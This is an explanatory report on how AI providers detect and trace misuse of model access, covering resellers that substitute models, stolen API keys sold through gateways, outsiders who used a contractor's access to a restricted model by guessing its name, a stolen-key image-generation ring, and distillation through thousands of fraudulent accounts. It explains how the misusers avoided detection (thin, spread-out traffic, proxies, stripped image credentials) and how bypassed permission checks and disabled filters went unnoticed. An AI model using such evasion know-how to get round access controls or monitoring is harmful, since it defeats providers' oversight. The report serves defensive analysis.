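The researchers began with papers from two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose code called a language model through an API, including 21 that used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other code that used the same addresses and identified 17 services, which appeared in 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

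The researchers tested only three of the 17 services, though Tom's Hardware reported that they audited all 17. They chose the three, which they called A, E and H, for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They tested eight models on each, which makes 24 combinations of service and model.

To identify the models, they used a fingerprinting method called LLMmap. It sends questions that different models tend to answer differently, and turns the answers into a list of numbers. It then compares this list, a, with a stored list, b, for each known model:

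distance = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

The best match is the known model at the smallest distance. The researchers counted a failure when the best match was not the advertised model. They also marked correct matches whose distance was more than 1.25 times the distance they measured for the developer's official service.

| Service | Matched the advertised model | Matched it, but at an unusual distance | Matched a different model |
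|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 11 |

Only 10 of the 24 combinations clearly matched what the seller advertised. To test LLMmap, Zhang and colleagues built six services, three honest and three that secretly substituted another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. At a 3% false positive rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms cannot account for the 11 failures.

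Some of the matches are doubtful. LLMmap matched GPT-5 on services A and E to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but these services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. A model that small could hardly score so high, so either LLMmap was wrong or the services sent different requests to different models. In four of the 11 failures, the match was a newer or larger model from the same developer, which a seller trying to save money would have little reason to supply.

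A correct match does not prove honest service either. LLMmap recognized Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced or turned off the model's reasoning to cut costs.

Results can also change quickly. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a later audit, tested 20 gateways in two rounds. It flagged six both times, but 7 of the 35 gateway-model combinations gained or lost a flag between rounds. A test on one day is therefore weak evidence about where a gateway will send requests a month later.

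### Marked test purchases

Outside auditors have to infer which model a gateway uses from its answers, but a lab could buy access through the gateway and check its own request logs to see whether the requests reach it. No AI provider appears to have reported doing this, and what follows is an inference from how gateways work.

The lab would subscribe to the gateway under an ordinary name and send a request containing a unique mark, such as a random string of 32 letters and digits. It would then search its logs for the mark, and any matching entry would show which key the gateway used. Such a string will practically never turn up by chance, so the search should have almost no false positives, which is a great advantage over usage anomaly detection.

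A match shows that the gateway used that key, but not that the key was stolen. The lab would then have to look at the account. If it belongs to a long-standing customer who has never heard of the gateway, the key was probably stolen. If the account was opened last week and has sent only gateway traffic, it probably belongs to the reseller. The account holder might also have sold the access, in which case asking about the gateway could warn them.

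One request reveals one key, and a gateway may have many. Suppose that a gateway has 100 keys and picks one at random for each request. The share of keys that the lab would expect to find after m marked requests is:

share found = 1 − (1 − 1/100)^m

The lab would have found about 63 of the 100 keys after 100 requests, and about 95 after 300. Finding all 100 would take about 520 requests on average. This would be very cheap on an unlimited plan at $60 a month, though the money would go to the gateway's operators.

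Real gateways may not choose keys at random, but there is some evidence that customers share keys. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source gateway programs and found that none tied a customer to a particular provider key by default. The lab could also look for other customers' keys arriving from the same network address as the first match. That might reveal much of the pool at once, unless the gateway sends requests from many addresses or shares an address with legitimate businesses.

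If the mark doesn't appear, the lab learns much less. The gateway may have sent the request to a cheaper model from another developer, as seems to have happened in several of the audit's combinations, or it may have used a different key pool that day. Some gateways also buy access from other gateways, so even a match leads to the last gateway in the chain, which may not be the one the lab paid.

The mark may also have reached the lab's model without the lab being able to find it, because the provider may keep no text for the customer whose key the gateway used. In that case, the provider could look for the mark as each request arrives, or match the time and token count instead. Token counts may be unreliable, though, since *What the Middleman Delivers* found five gateways that reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. If a gateway really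 adds that much text, rather than only inflating the bill, the count in the lab's log will not match the request the lab sent.

In the closest published experiment, researchers looking for malicious gateways found 17 that accessed decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud, according to Risky Bulletin. The experiment tested whether gateways steal from their customers, not whether they use stolen keys, but it relied on the same idea of sending something unique through a gateway and watching for it elsewhere.

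A lab could not run the search alone for many of the thefts Google described. The thieves used models through the victims' cloud accounts, so the cloud company held the request logs. If a lab bought access to its own model from Jet Night and the request went through a stolen Bedrock account, Amazon would have to search its logs for the mark.

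## Claude Mythos Preview: outsiders using a contractor's access

In April 2026, a small group of outsiders reportedly used a restricted Anthropic model for two weeks, getting in partly through a contractor who had legitimate access for work. No burst of requests or unusually large charge exposed them, whereas stolen keys sold through a gateway usually produce a bill that somebody notices.

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected organizations access to the model so they could secure their systems before attackers had anything similar. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions around 40 other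 organizations.

### What the source claimed and what Anthropic confirmed

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the news on April 21. A handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since, according to one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal.

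The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord where members look for information about unreleased models. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the source worked for one of Anthropic's contractors, and the group combined the source's access with common internet research tools. They then guessed where to find the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group used details of Anthropic's past practices to make this guess, and that hackers had taken those details from the AI training company Mercor.

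Guessing a model's name can work because each request names the model it is for, and a developer's model names tend to follow a pattern. Anyone with a valid key and the right name can call the model unless the provider also checks whether that key is allowed to use it. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, an outside expert, told eSecurity Planet for its article *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the group reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". If so, the permission check was missing or too permissive, either at Anthropic or in the contractor's system.

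Most of the story rests on the unnamed source:

| Claim | Who made it | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could use Mythos Preview | The source | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
| They first reached it on April 7 | The source | Possibly the documents that Bloomberg viewed |
| A contractor's access and a guessed location let them in | The source | Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a vendor |
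| They did no cybersecurity work with it | The source | None |
| The access did not extend beyond the vendor's environment | Anthropic | Anthropic had found no evidence that it did |

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access". The live demonstration is the best early evidence, but a reporter watching a demonstration, like a customer using a gateway, can't be certain which model is answering.

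### An outside tip

No public evidence shows that Anthropic knew about the access before an outsider told it. Journalists normally ask a company for comment before publishing, so Anthropic may have learned of the access from Bloomberg shortly before the story ran.

Anthropic gave a fuller account on August 14 in a Risk Report on its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes the incident, which began with an outside tip in April. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors, which supply people to write and rate training examples, had exploited a flaw to get an API key and then used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody had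 taken weights, reached customer data or breached the core networks.

This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported. The month, the model and the contractors match, and April 7 to April 21 is two weeks. But Anthropic did not identify Bloomberg's group or date the tip, and some details differ. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the employer of Bloomberg's source evaluated Anthropic's models, which is different work from data labeling, and the source spoke of a guessed location rather than a flaw that exposed a key. There may have been two leaks in the same month, in which case Anthropic seems to have learned of both from outsiders.

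If there was only one incident, the misuse lasted about 336 hours before detection and at most 90 minutes after it. Stopping it immediately on detection would have shortened it by less than half a percent, so almost all the possible improvement was in detecting it sooner.

Anthropic was also lucky that somebody talked. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies, so a leak "was bound to happen". For example, if 2,000 people had access and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month would be 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%.

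Lindner also argued that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. The incident is weak evidence for that, since a contractor helped the group. But a government's spies would not have shown Bloomberg their access, as this group did, and no other way of discovering them is on record.

### Sixty requests among ten thousand

The group apparently tried to avoid attention. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the group's members kept to simple tasks, such as building websites.

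Nobody has published the vendor's traffic, so this example assumes an average of 10,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 1,500. Five outsiders who send 12 requests each add 60 a day, which raises the z-score by 60 / 1,500 = 0.04, compared with 0.95 in the METR example. Adding up these small excesses over time doesn't help much, because a detector would need (3 / 0.04)² = 5,625 days of data, or more than 15 years, for the average excess to reach three standard errors. Growth of just 0.6% in the vendor's legitimate work would also produce the same increase.

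Real contractor traffic can be much heavier. About 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to the Risk Report. That is roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, so an extra 60 a day would be about one in every 6,700.

A rule that lists who may call Mythos Preview would have flagged the first request from anyone else. It needs no baseline and works however lightly the outsiders use the model. The provider can also refuse the request, which contains the misuse as soon as it is detected. False alarms come mainly from legitimate users who aren't on the list yet. If four people join a project each month and an administrator forgets to add one of them, the rule produces one false alarm a month, and the person locked out will soon report the problem.

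However, whether the rule would stop the outsiders depends on what it lists. A list of approved organizations would let them through if it included the contractor's employer. A list of approved keys would stop them if the contractor's key was meant for other models, as Fry's description suggests. But if the contractor was supposed to have access to Mythos Preview and shared the login, both lists would allow the outsiders' requests.

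### Telling the contractor from the contractor's friends

To detect a shared login, the provider or vendor has to distinguish between people who use the same credentials. Vendors often make this harder by giving a whole team one account, which hides both the extra use and its source.

Giving each worker a named login helps with both problems. Suppose the vendor's 10,000 daily requests come from 200 workers who each send about 50, with a standard deviation of 15. The vendor's total can still have a standard deviation of 1,500, because projects start and stop for many workers at once. If the outsiders use one worker's login, their 60 requests raise that login's z-score by 4, but raise the z-score of the vendor's total by only 0.04. The login may also be active at 3 a.m. or in two conversations at once. These signs aren't conclusive, since people work late and run automated scripts, but the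 vendor can ask the worker about them.

A key tied to a device is harder to share. The device keeps a secret in a chip that does not release it and uses the secret to sign each login, so someone who has only the password cannot log in. This works very well against stolen passwords and casual sharing, but less well against a contractor who is determined to help outsiders, because the contractor can let them use the approved device.

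Restricting access to approved networks is a weaker safeguard in this case. With this restriction, the provider accepts requests only from the vendor's network addresses, which stops a copied key from working on a home computer. But Anthropic was investigating access through a vendor's environment. If the outsiders sent their requests from the vendor's systems, those requests came from an approved address.

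The last signal is what the requests are about. A company that hires people to test a model for security flaws does not expect them to build websites. Suppose an automated check flags all 60 of the outsiders' requests and wrongly flags 100 of the vendor's 10,000 legitimate requests, or 1%. Then 60 of the 160 alarms are real, or about 38%, compared with 1% in the earlier example of a million keys.

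Counting flags by login improves this further. The 100 false flags would be spread over 200 workers, about one per worker every two days, while all 60 true flags would fall on a single login. But the check needs a narrow job to compare requests with. Most people on Anthropic's feedback platforms could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so they might reasonably request a website.

### What the lab can see

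Who can use these signals depends on whose system handles the requests. If a vendor's system forwards its workers' requests under one key, the vendor can tell which worker sent each request, but the lab can tell only that it came from the vendor. To identify the worker, the lab can issue a key to each worker or require the vendor to attach a worker's identifier to every request. The second option relies on the vendor's system to attach the right identifier.

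If the customer reaches the model through a cloud company, that company checks the login and may also store the prompts and responses. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes where this text goes for Mythos-class models. Some customers have instead had a zero data retention agreement. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that, under this agreement, automated systems analyze prompts and responses and then discard them.

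| Arrangement | Where the text is afterwards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform, with retention | At Anthropic, for 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, with retention | At the cloud company, for 30 days |
| Zero data retention | Nowhere |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | In the customer's own cloud account |

Providers can still look for shared logins under zero data retention. Lists of approved users, device keys and approved networks don't require the text of requests. A check on subject matter does, but it can run as each request arrives. The provider could then discard the text and, if the agreement allowed it, keep a count of flags for each login.

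With zero data retention, a provider cannot go back and check past traffic for misuse. The Risk Report describes a case where Anthropic needed to do this. For eleven months, all traffic through the human feedback platforms ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons, because a setting meant for internal use had switched them off. The same setting had switched off the logging of what the filters would have caught, so nobody saw a warning. When Anthropic discovered the problem, it still had the transcripts, so it could run another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

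A 30-day limit would have covered the two weeks of Mythos access and the three weeks of the METR theft, but not the whole period for which xAI's key was exposed.

### The objection to keeping the text

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic made 30-day data retention a condition of using its Mythos-class models, including for business customers who previously had zero data retention. It argued that some misuse is visible only across many requests. For example, attackers may try to get past a model's safeguards by sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will succeed, and each may look like an ordinary failed attempt. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had also seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across requests.

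Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries. A bank or law firm that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own clients, change its contracts and audit the new storage. Some of the text is legally privileged or could move a share price, and strict rules about who may read it exclude reviewers at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists the retention rule among the reasons Anthropic struggled against its rivals in the third quarter.

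Anthropic first replied that it would rarely look at the stored conversations. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that an automated system has flagged, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days. These protections are sensible, but a bank that isn't allowed to give privileged documents to an outside company would still be doing so, even if nobody there read them.

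Its second reply was better. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. As described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the system works as follows:

1. The customer stores the record of its use in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of that record for signs of serious misuse, including stolen or leaked credentials.
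3. A warning goes directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Nobody at Anthropic has to read anything.

OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system with a similar purpose, the month before, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

Anthropic's software has to read every request to answer it, though some customers will still dislike that, so the main question is whether the text needs to be stored afterwards. A count of flags might well be enough to catch an outsider using a contractor's login. It would not catch an attack split into harmless-looking pieces, because no single piece would raise a flag. Anthropic seems right that catching such attacks requires some stored text, and letting the customer hold it is a reasonable compromise.

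The arrangement suits an ordinary stolen key, because the customer is the victim and can easily check with colleagues. However, as Help Net Security points out, the customer now has to review the alerts, and a small firm may have nobody to do it. An intruder who controls the customer's cloud account might also be able to reach the records and warnings there, much as Unit 42 found with spending limits. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether its systems can compare records held by different customers, which is how a provider would spot one reseller using fifty stolen keys.

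Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. In the meantime, it gave eligible customers zero data retention on two of its most capable public models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Until those customers switch to the system, Anthropic has no stored text from their accounts to search for signs that someone used a stolen key.

With contractors like those in the Mythos incident, it would be a mistake to send the warning only to the customer. The customer would be the vendor whose worker shared the access, and the vendor may lose its contract if it reports the leak to the lab. The privacy objection is also much weaker for contractors who test or train a model, because their job is to produce text for the lab. A lab can reasonably keep all of that text, read it when something looks wrong, and require a named login for each person allowed to use a restricted model.

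## From accounts to operators: how Microsoft and Anthropic traced misuse

When a provider revokes a stolen key, the people using it can switch to another one. Stopping them for longer usually requires identifying them, and Microsoft and Anthropic have each described an investigation that tried to do so. Microsoft started with customers' stolen keys and identified a group that built and sold tools for using them. Anthropic started with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese AI labs. These accounts were opened under false pretenses rather than stolen, so there was no customer to notice a strange bill.

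### Stolen keys and prohibited images

Azure OpenAI Service is Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. According to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited content. It found that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft calls the group behind this Storm-2139 and alleges that it made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

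Microsoft detected the misuse from its content, whereas METR and Google's victims had to rely on unusual spending. Azure's software scores prompts and images for harm and tracks how often and how badly each customer's requests break the rules. A batch of sexual images on an accounting firm's account would stand out even if it cost only a few dollars. But a thief who asks for ordinary pictures avoids this signal. Three of the users Microsoft later found had apparently made nothing that broke its rules.

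Microsoft dates the misuse from July 26 to at least September 17, 2024. If it began on July 26, Microsoft noticed within about five days. But July 26 may only be the date of the earliest use that Microsoft could prove. Microsoft alleges that the group devised its scheme before July. Azure keeps prompts and images for at most 30 days, so a search at the end of July could not have found any from June or earlier.

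The misuse continued for about seven weeks after Microsoft discovered it, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic needed in the Mythos case. Microsoft says it would have continued for longer if the company had not invalidated and replaced the customers' keys, but does not explain the delay. The group had keys from several customers, so Microsoft may have had to find them one at a time, or it may have let some of the use continue while it collected evidence. According to the complaint, the group was still communicating about the scheme in January 2025, though the draft has the word "DATE" where the exact day should be.

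### From keys to tools, and from tools to people

The group's customers used de3u, a program with a simple screen for requesting images. It sent their requests to a proxy server, which forwarded them to Azure with stolen keys and then saved the images on a computer rented from Amazon. Requests made with keys stolen from unrelated companies would therefore have had the same form and passed through the same servers, which is a good reason to treat several thefts as one operation.

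The images were also evidence, because Azure attaches Content Credentials, a record inside the file identifying the service that made the image. Tech Edition (2025) reports that Microsoft's investigators used provenance tools of this kind, together with public information, to trace the group. However, the group's software could remove the credentials and substitute its own data.

Microsoft traced the tools to people partly through names the group had left in public. The code for de3u was on GitHub under the account "notfiz", and its developer, allegedly a person in Iran, went by "Fiz". Microsoft alleges that Fiz controlled the code, the page that distributed it and some of the stolen keys. It also connects "Drago" in the United Kingdom and "Asakuri" in Vietnam to versions of the proxy, and "cg-dot" in Hong Kong to a version for Google's cloud that apparently used stolen Google credentials.

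The lawsuit was itself a way to investigate, because a US company can sue people it cannot yet name and then use discovery, a court process for demanding records, to identify them. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that by late February 2025 the company had named four and identified two more, in Illinois and Florida, whom it kept anonymous to protect possible criminal investigations. It had also found new users of the service who appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Investigators rarely find the buyers, and Microsoft does not specify how it did, but the proxy logged its users' prompts, so its records would have been an obvious place to look.

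Members of the group also supplied leads. In January 2025 Microsoft seized a website the group depended on, and the court made the filings public. People on the group's channels began guessing who the defendants were, and one linked Fiz to a first name and a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and one message described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. Tips like these help investigators decide where to look, but someone trying to shift blame has a reason to lie. Control of a server or a code repository is much better evidence, because the hosting company's records can confirm it.

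Microsoft was less certain about how the keys had leaked. In its complaint, it said the precise method was unknown, but in a blog post the same day, it said the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources. Both accounts may be right if the method differed between keys.

The lawsuit disrupted the group but does not seem to have led to a public verdict. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists no coverage of the case after the seizure in January 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations that runs to June 2026, reports that the seizure cut off the group's revenue. It mentions no arrests in this case, though it mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for others. Microsoft was preparing criminal referrals in early 2025, and criminal investigations can stay secret for years.

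### Sixteen million exchanges, spread thinly

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the labs got around this through reseller gateways built on large networks of fraudulent accounts.

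| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic connected them to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

Sixteen million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, through 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. Over a month, that would be 22 a day, which is normal for someone who uses Claude at work. An alarm set low enough to catch these accounts would flag a large share of honest customers.

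Moonshot's accounts were used more heavily than the overall average. It used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so if it had fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. Even this is not much for an account used by a company's software, which can easily send thousands of requests a day.

The accounts stood out as a group because they sent similar requests. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but Anthropic describes variations arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If 300 accounts sent 30,000 variations, each would have sent an average of only 100. Honest companies repeat prompts at least that often, because their software sends the same instructions every time. The same instructions coming from 300 supposedly unrelated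 customers are much harder to explain.

Microsoft's annual digital defense report (2025) describes the same problem with logins. Attackers may try passwords too slowly to exceed a rate limit, but the attempts form a pattern that a detector can recognize.

### Linking accounts step by step

Anthropic has listed some of its signals but has not published its method. A common way to link accounts works as follows:

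1. Treat each account as a node, or point, in a network.
2. Draw a link between two accounts that share something, such as a network address, a payment card, busy hours or a pattern of prompts.
3. Give each link a weight that depends on how rarely unrelated accounts share that feature.
4. Find clusters of accounts that strong links connect.
5. Test each cluster against evidence that played no part in building it.

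The weights matter because there are so many pairs of accounts. A provider with 1,000,000 accounts has about 500 billion pairs. If one operator runs 1,000 of the accounts, about 500,000 pairs share that operator, or one pair in a million. This makes the base-rate problem a hundred times worse than in the earlier example, where thieves held one key in 10,000.

A simple weight compares how often the feature appears in the two kinds of pair:

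weight = log₁₀ (share of same-operator pairs with the feature / share of unrelated pairs with it)

The shares in this table are invented for illustration.

| Shared feature | Same-operator pairs | Unrelated pairs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 |
| Unusual prompt pattern | 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 3 |
| Busy hours | 50% | 1 in 20 | 1 |

Since only one pair in a million has the same operator, a pair needs a total weight of 6 for a common operator to be as likely as not. A shared card alone is not quite enough, but a shared card and the same busy hours add up to 6. If the accounts also share the unusual prompt pattern, the total is 9 and the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of a common operator.

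Adding the weights is valid only if the features are independent. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that somebody was spreading the work across them. The payment methods are fairly independent evidence, but one script could produce both the traffic patterns and the timing, so counting them separately could overstate the strength of the link.

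Clusters can include accounts that have nothing directly in common. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a prompt pattern with C, then A and C end up in the same cluster. This helps find operators who use a new card for every few accounts, but one false link can also merge two unrelated groups.

False links can merge many unrelated accounts into one cluster. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that a giant cluster starts to form once random links average more than one per node. At an average of two, about 80% of the nodes belong to it. Among 1,000,000 accounts, a coincidental match between only one pair in 500,000 would give each account an average of two links. A provider that linked accounts on that match alone would conclude that most of its customers were a single operation.

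### When a shared proxy joins strangers

In practice, false links tend to come from shared network addresses. Suppose an operator has 300 accounts that the provider has already linked by payment card. Forty of them connect through a commercial proxy that gives all its users the same address, and 500 honest customers use that proxy too. If the provider links every pair of accounts that share an address, it gets one cluster of 800 accounts, most of which belong to honest customers.

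If each of the 500 honest customers works in a different office where ten people share an address, the same rule adds another 4,500 accounts to the cluster. The cluster now has 5,300 accounts, and only about 6% belong to the operator. Banning all of them would cut off 5,000 honest customers because they or a colleague had used a proxy.

An address that hundreds of accounts use should therefore have a very low weight. The provider can also require a second signal. Suppose 270 of the operator's accounts show an unusual prompt pattern, as do 1% of the 5,000 honest ones. That leaves 320 accounts, few enough for staff to check by hand, and 84% of them belong to the operator. Prompts can also mislead, because many customers may copy the same one from a popular tutorial.

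Reseller gateways cause a different problem, because one reseller controls the accounts but many customers send requests through them. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic can reasonably close every account in such a network, since all of them are fraudulent. But linking the accounts identifies only the reseller, whose customers may include researchers who wanted cheap access.

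To attribute particular requests to a lab, an investigator has to sort the requests inside each account by sender. If a lab sent only 60% of a pool of 13 million requests, attributing the whole pool to it would overstate its use by 5.2 million. Anthropic has not explained how it separated the labs' requests from everyone else's.

The provider's response must also depend on how the operator got the accounts. In a case like Storm-2139, most of the linked keys belong to victims, so the provider should replace those keys, as Microsoft did, and leave the accounts open.

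### A campaign caught while it was running

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

This is better than learning of misuse from a journalist, but it does not show how quickly Anthropic detected the misuse. Anthropic gives no start date for any of the three campaigns, so outsiders cannot calculate how long each one ran before it was detected. Anthropic could have caught MiniMax after a thousand exchanges or after 12 million. It also does not say whether it caught the other two campaigns while they were running.

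Watching a live campaign produces evidence, but it also lets the operator collect more model responses. If MiniMax's campaign lasted 100 days, it averaged 130,000 exchanges a day, so one extra day of observation would have given it almost as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in total. However, proxy networks replace banned accounts with new ones, and a provider that closes suspicious accounts immediately, before mapping the network, may not recognize the replacements.

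Anthropic has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it identified as the routes fraudsters used most. Checks at sign-up seem especially worthwhile because they are the only defense that acts before the first exchange with the model. They don't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the key's owner has already passed the checks.

### How strong the attributions are

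Account linking can show that one operator controls many accounts, but identifying that operator requires further evidence. Showing that a lab trained a model on the answers requires evidence from the lab or from the model itself. A watermark can sometimes provide the evidence from the model.

Anthropic's most persuasive evidence is the metadata, the information that accompanies each request. If it is as Anthropic describes, the attribution to Moonshot is probably right. Millions of exchanges are too many for a researcher's private use, and it is hard to see why anyone would forge a researcher's details and run up such a large bill to frame Moonshot's senior staff. However, Anthropic has not published any of the metadata or specified which details matched.

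The match with MiniMax's product plans is weaker evidence. If an AI lab releases a major model every 90 days, and a campaign counts as a match when it ends within the 14 days before a release, an innocent lab would match by chance about 16% of the time. Among ten such labs, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.844¹⁰, or about 82%, so timing is a poor way to pick a suspect.

A match is more useful for testing a suspicion that rests on other evidence, which is how Anthropic describes using it. If investigators were already 90% sure, and a guilty lab would always match, the match would raise their confidence to about 98%. The rapid switch to the new Claude model adds little, because almost any heavy user of Claude might have done the same.

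Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the three labs and argues in its report that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Someone else should therefore check the evidence, though Anthropic's interest is no reason to think it invented the campaigns. In some cases, unnamed industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that February, and that Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. These reports make it more credible that such attacks occur, but they don't confirm who was behind Anthropic's 24,000 accounts.

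The US government repeated the charge in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of using "tens of thousands" of proxy accounts. Anthropic's figure is on the same scale, so the White House may have relied on Anthropic's report, and the two can't be counted as independent.

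Microsoft's evidence is easier to check than Anthropic's. Outsiders could look up the code, websites and aliases it listed, and the people it named can answer in court. Its claims are still allegations, and some of the details connecting aliases to people are not public. But a defendant could disprove Microsoft's specific claims, such as who controlled a particular repository, whereas DeepSeek could do little to disprove a claim about metadata it has never seen.

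### What the September advisory added

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the most detailed accusation so far. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named the three labs Anthropic had identified and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused the six of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They listed which models each firm had used and roughly when.

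The advisory alleged that, besides proxies, the firms used cloud companies and services that combine many models and hide details about the user. It said they also bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and that their systems switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. A provider that sees only its own traffic might lose track of the firms when they switch, so the agencies urged AI and cloud companies to compare what they see.

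Beijing rejected the accusations the next day. The foreign ministry called them unfounded, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

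The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that labs routinely distill their own models. But this doesn't answer the complaint about access, because a lab that opens accounts under false pretenses to get around a ban has broken the provider's terms whatever it does with the answers. The ministry could have replied more effectively by disputing the allegations about the accounts, though that is difficult when nobody has published a list of them.

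Some of the advisory's details look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models existed. It later updated R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant those versions, but the period would still be wrong.

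The entry for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so using it required no unauthorized access. The entry for MiniMax includes its use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for everyday software work, which is not distillation, though it may well have broken Anthropic's terms.

The accusations may still be true despite these errors. The agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish, possibly including evidence from inside the companies that would not appear in any provider's logs. However, their entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot include no account numbers, network addresses or logs, so the advisory contains more claims than Anthropic made, but they are no easier to verify. Readers who doubted Anthropic's attributions have little reason to change their minds, and the mistakes about dates suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully.

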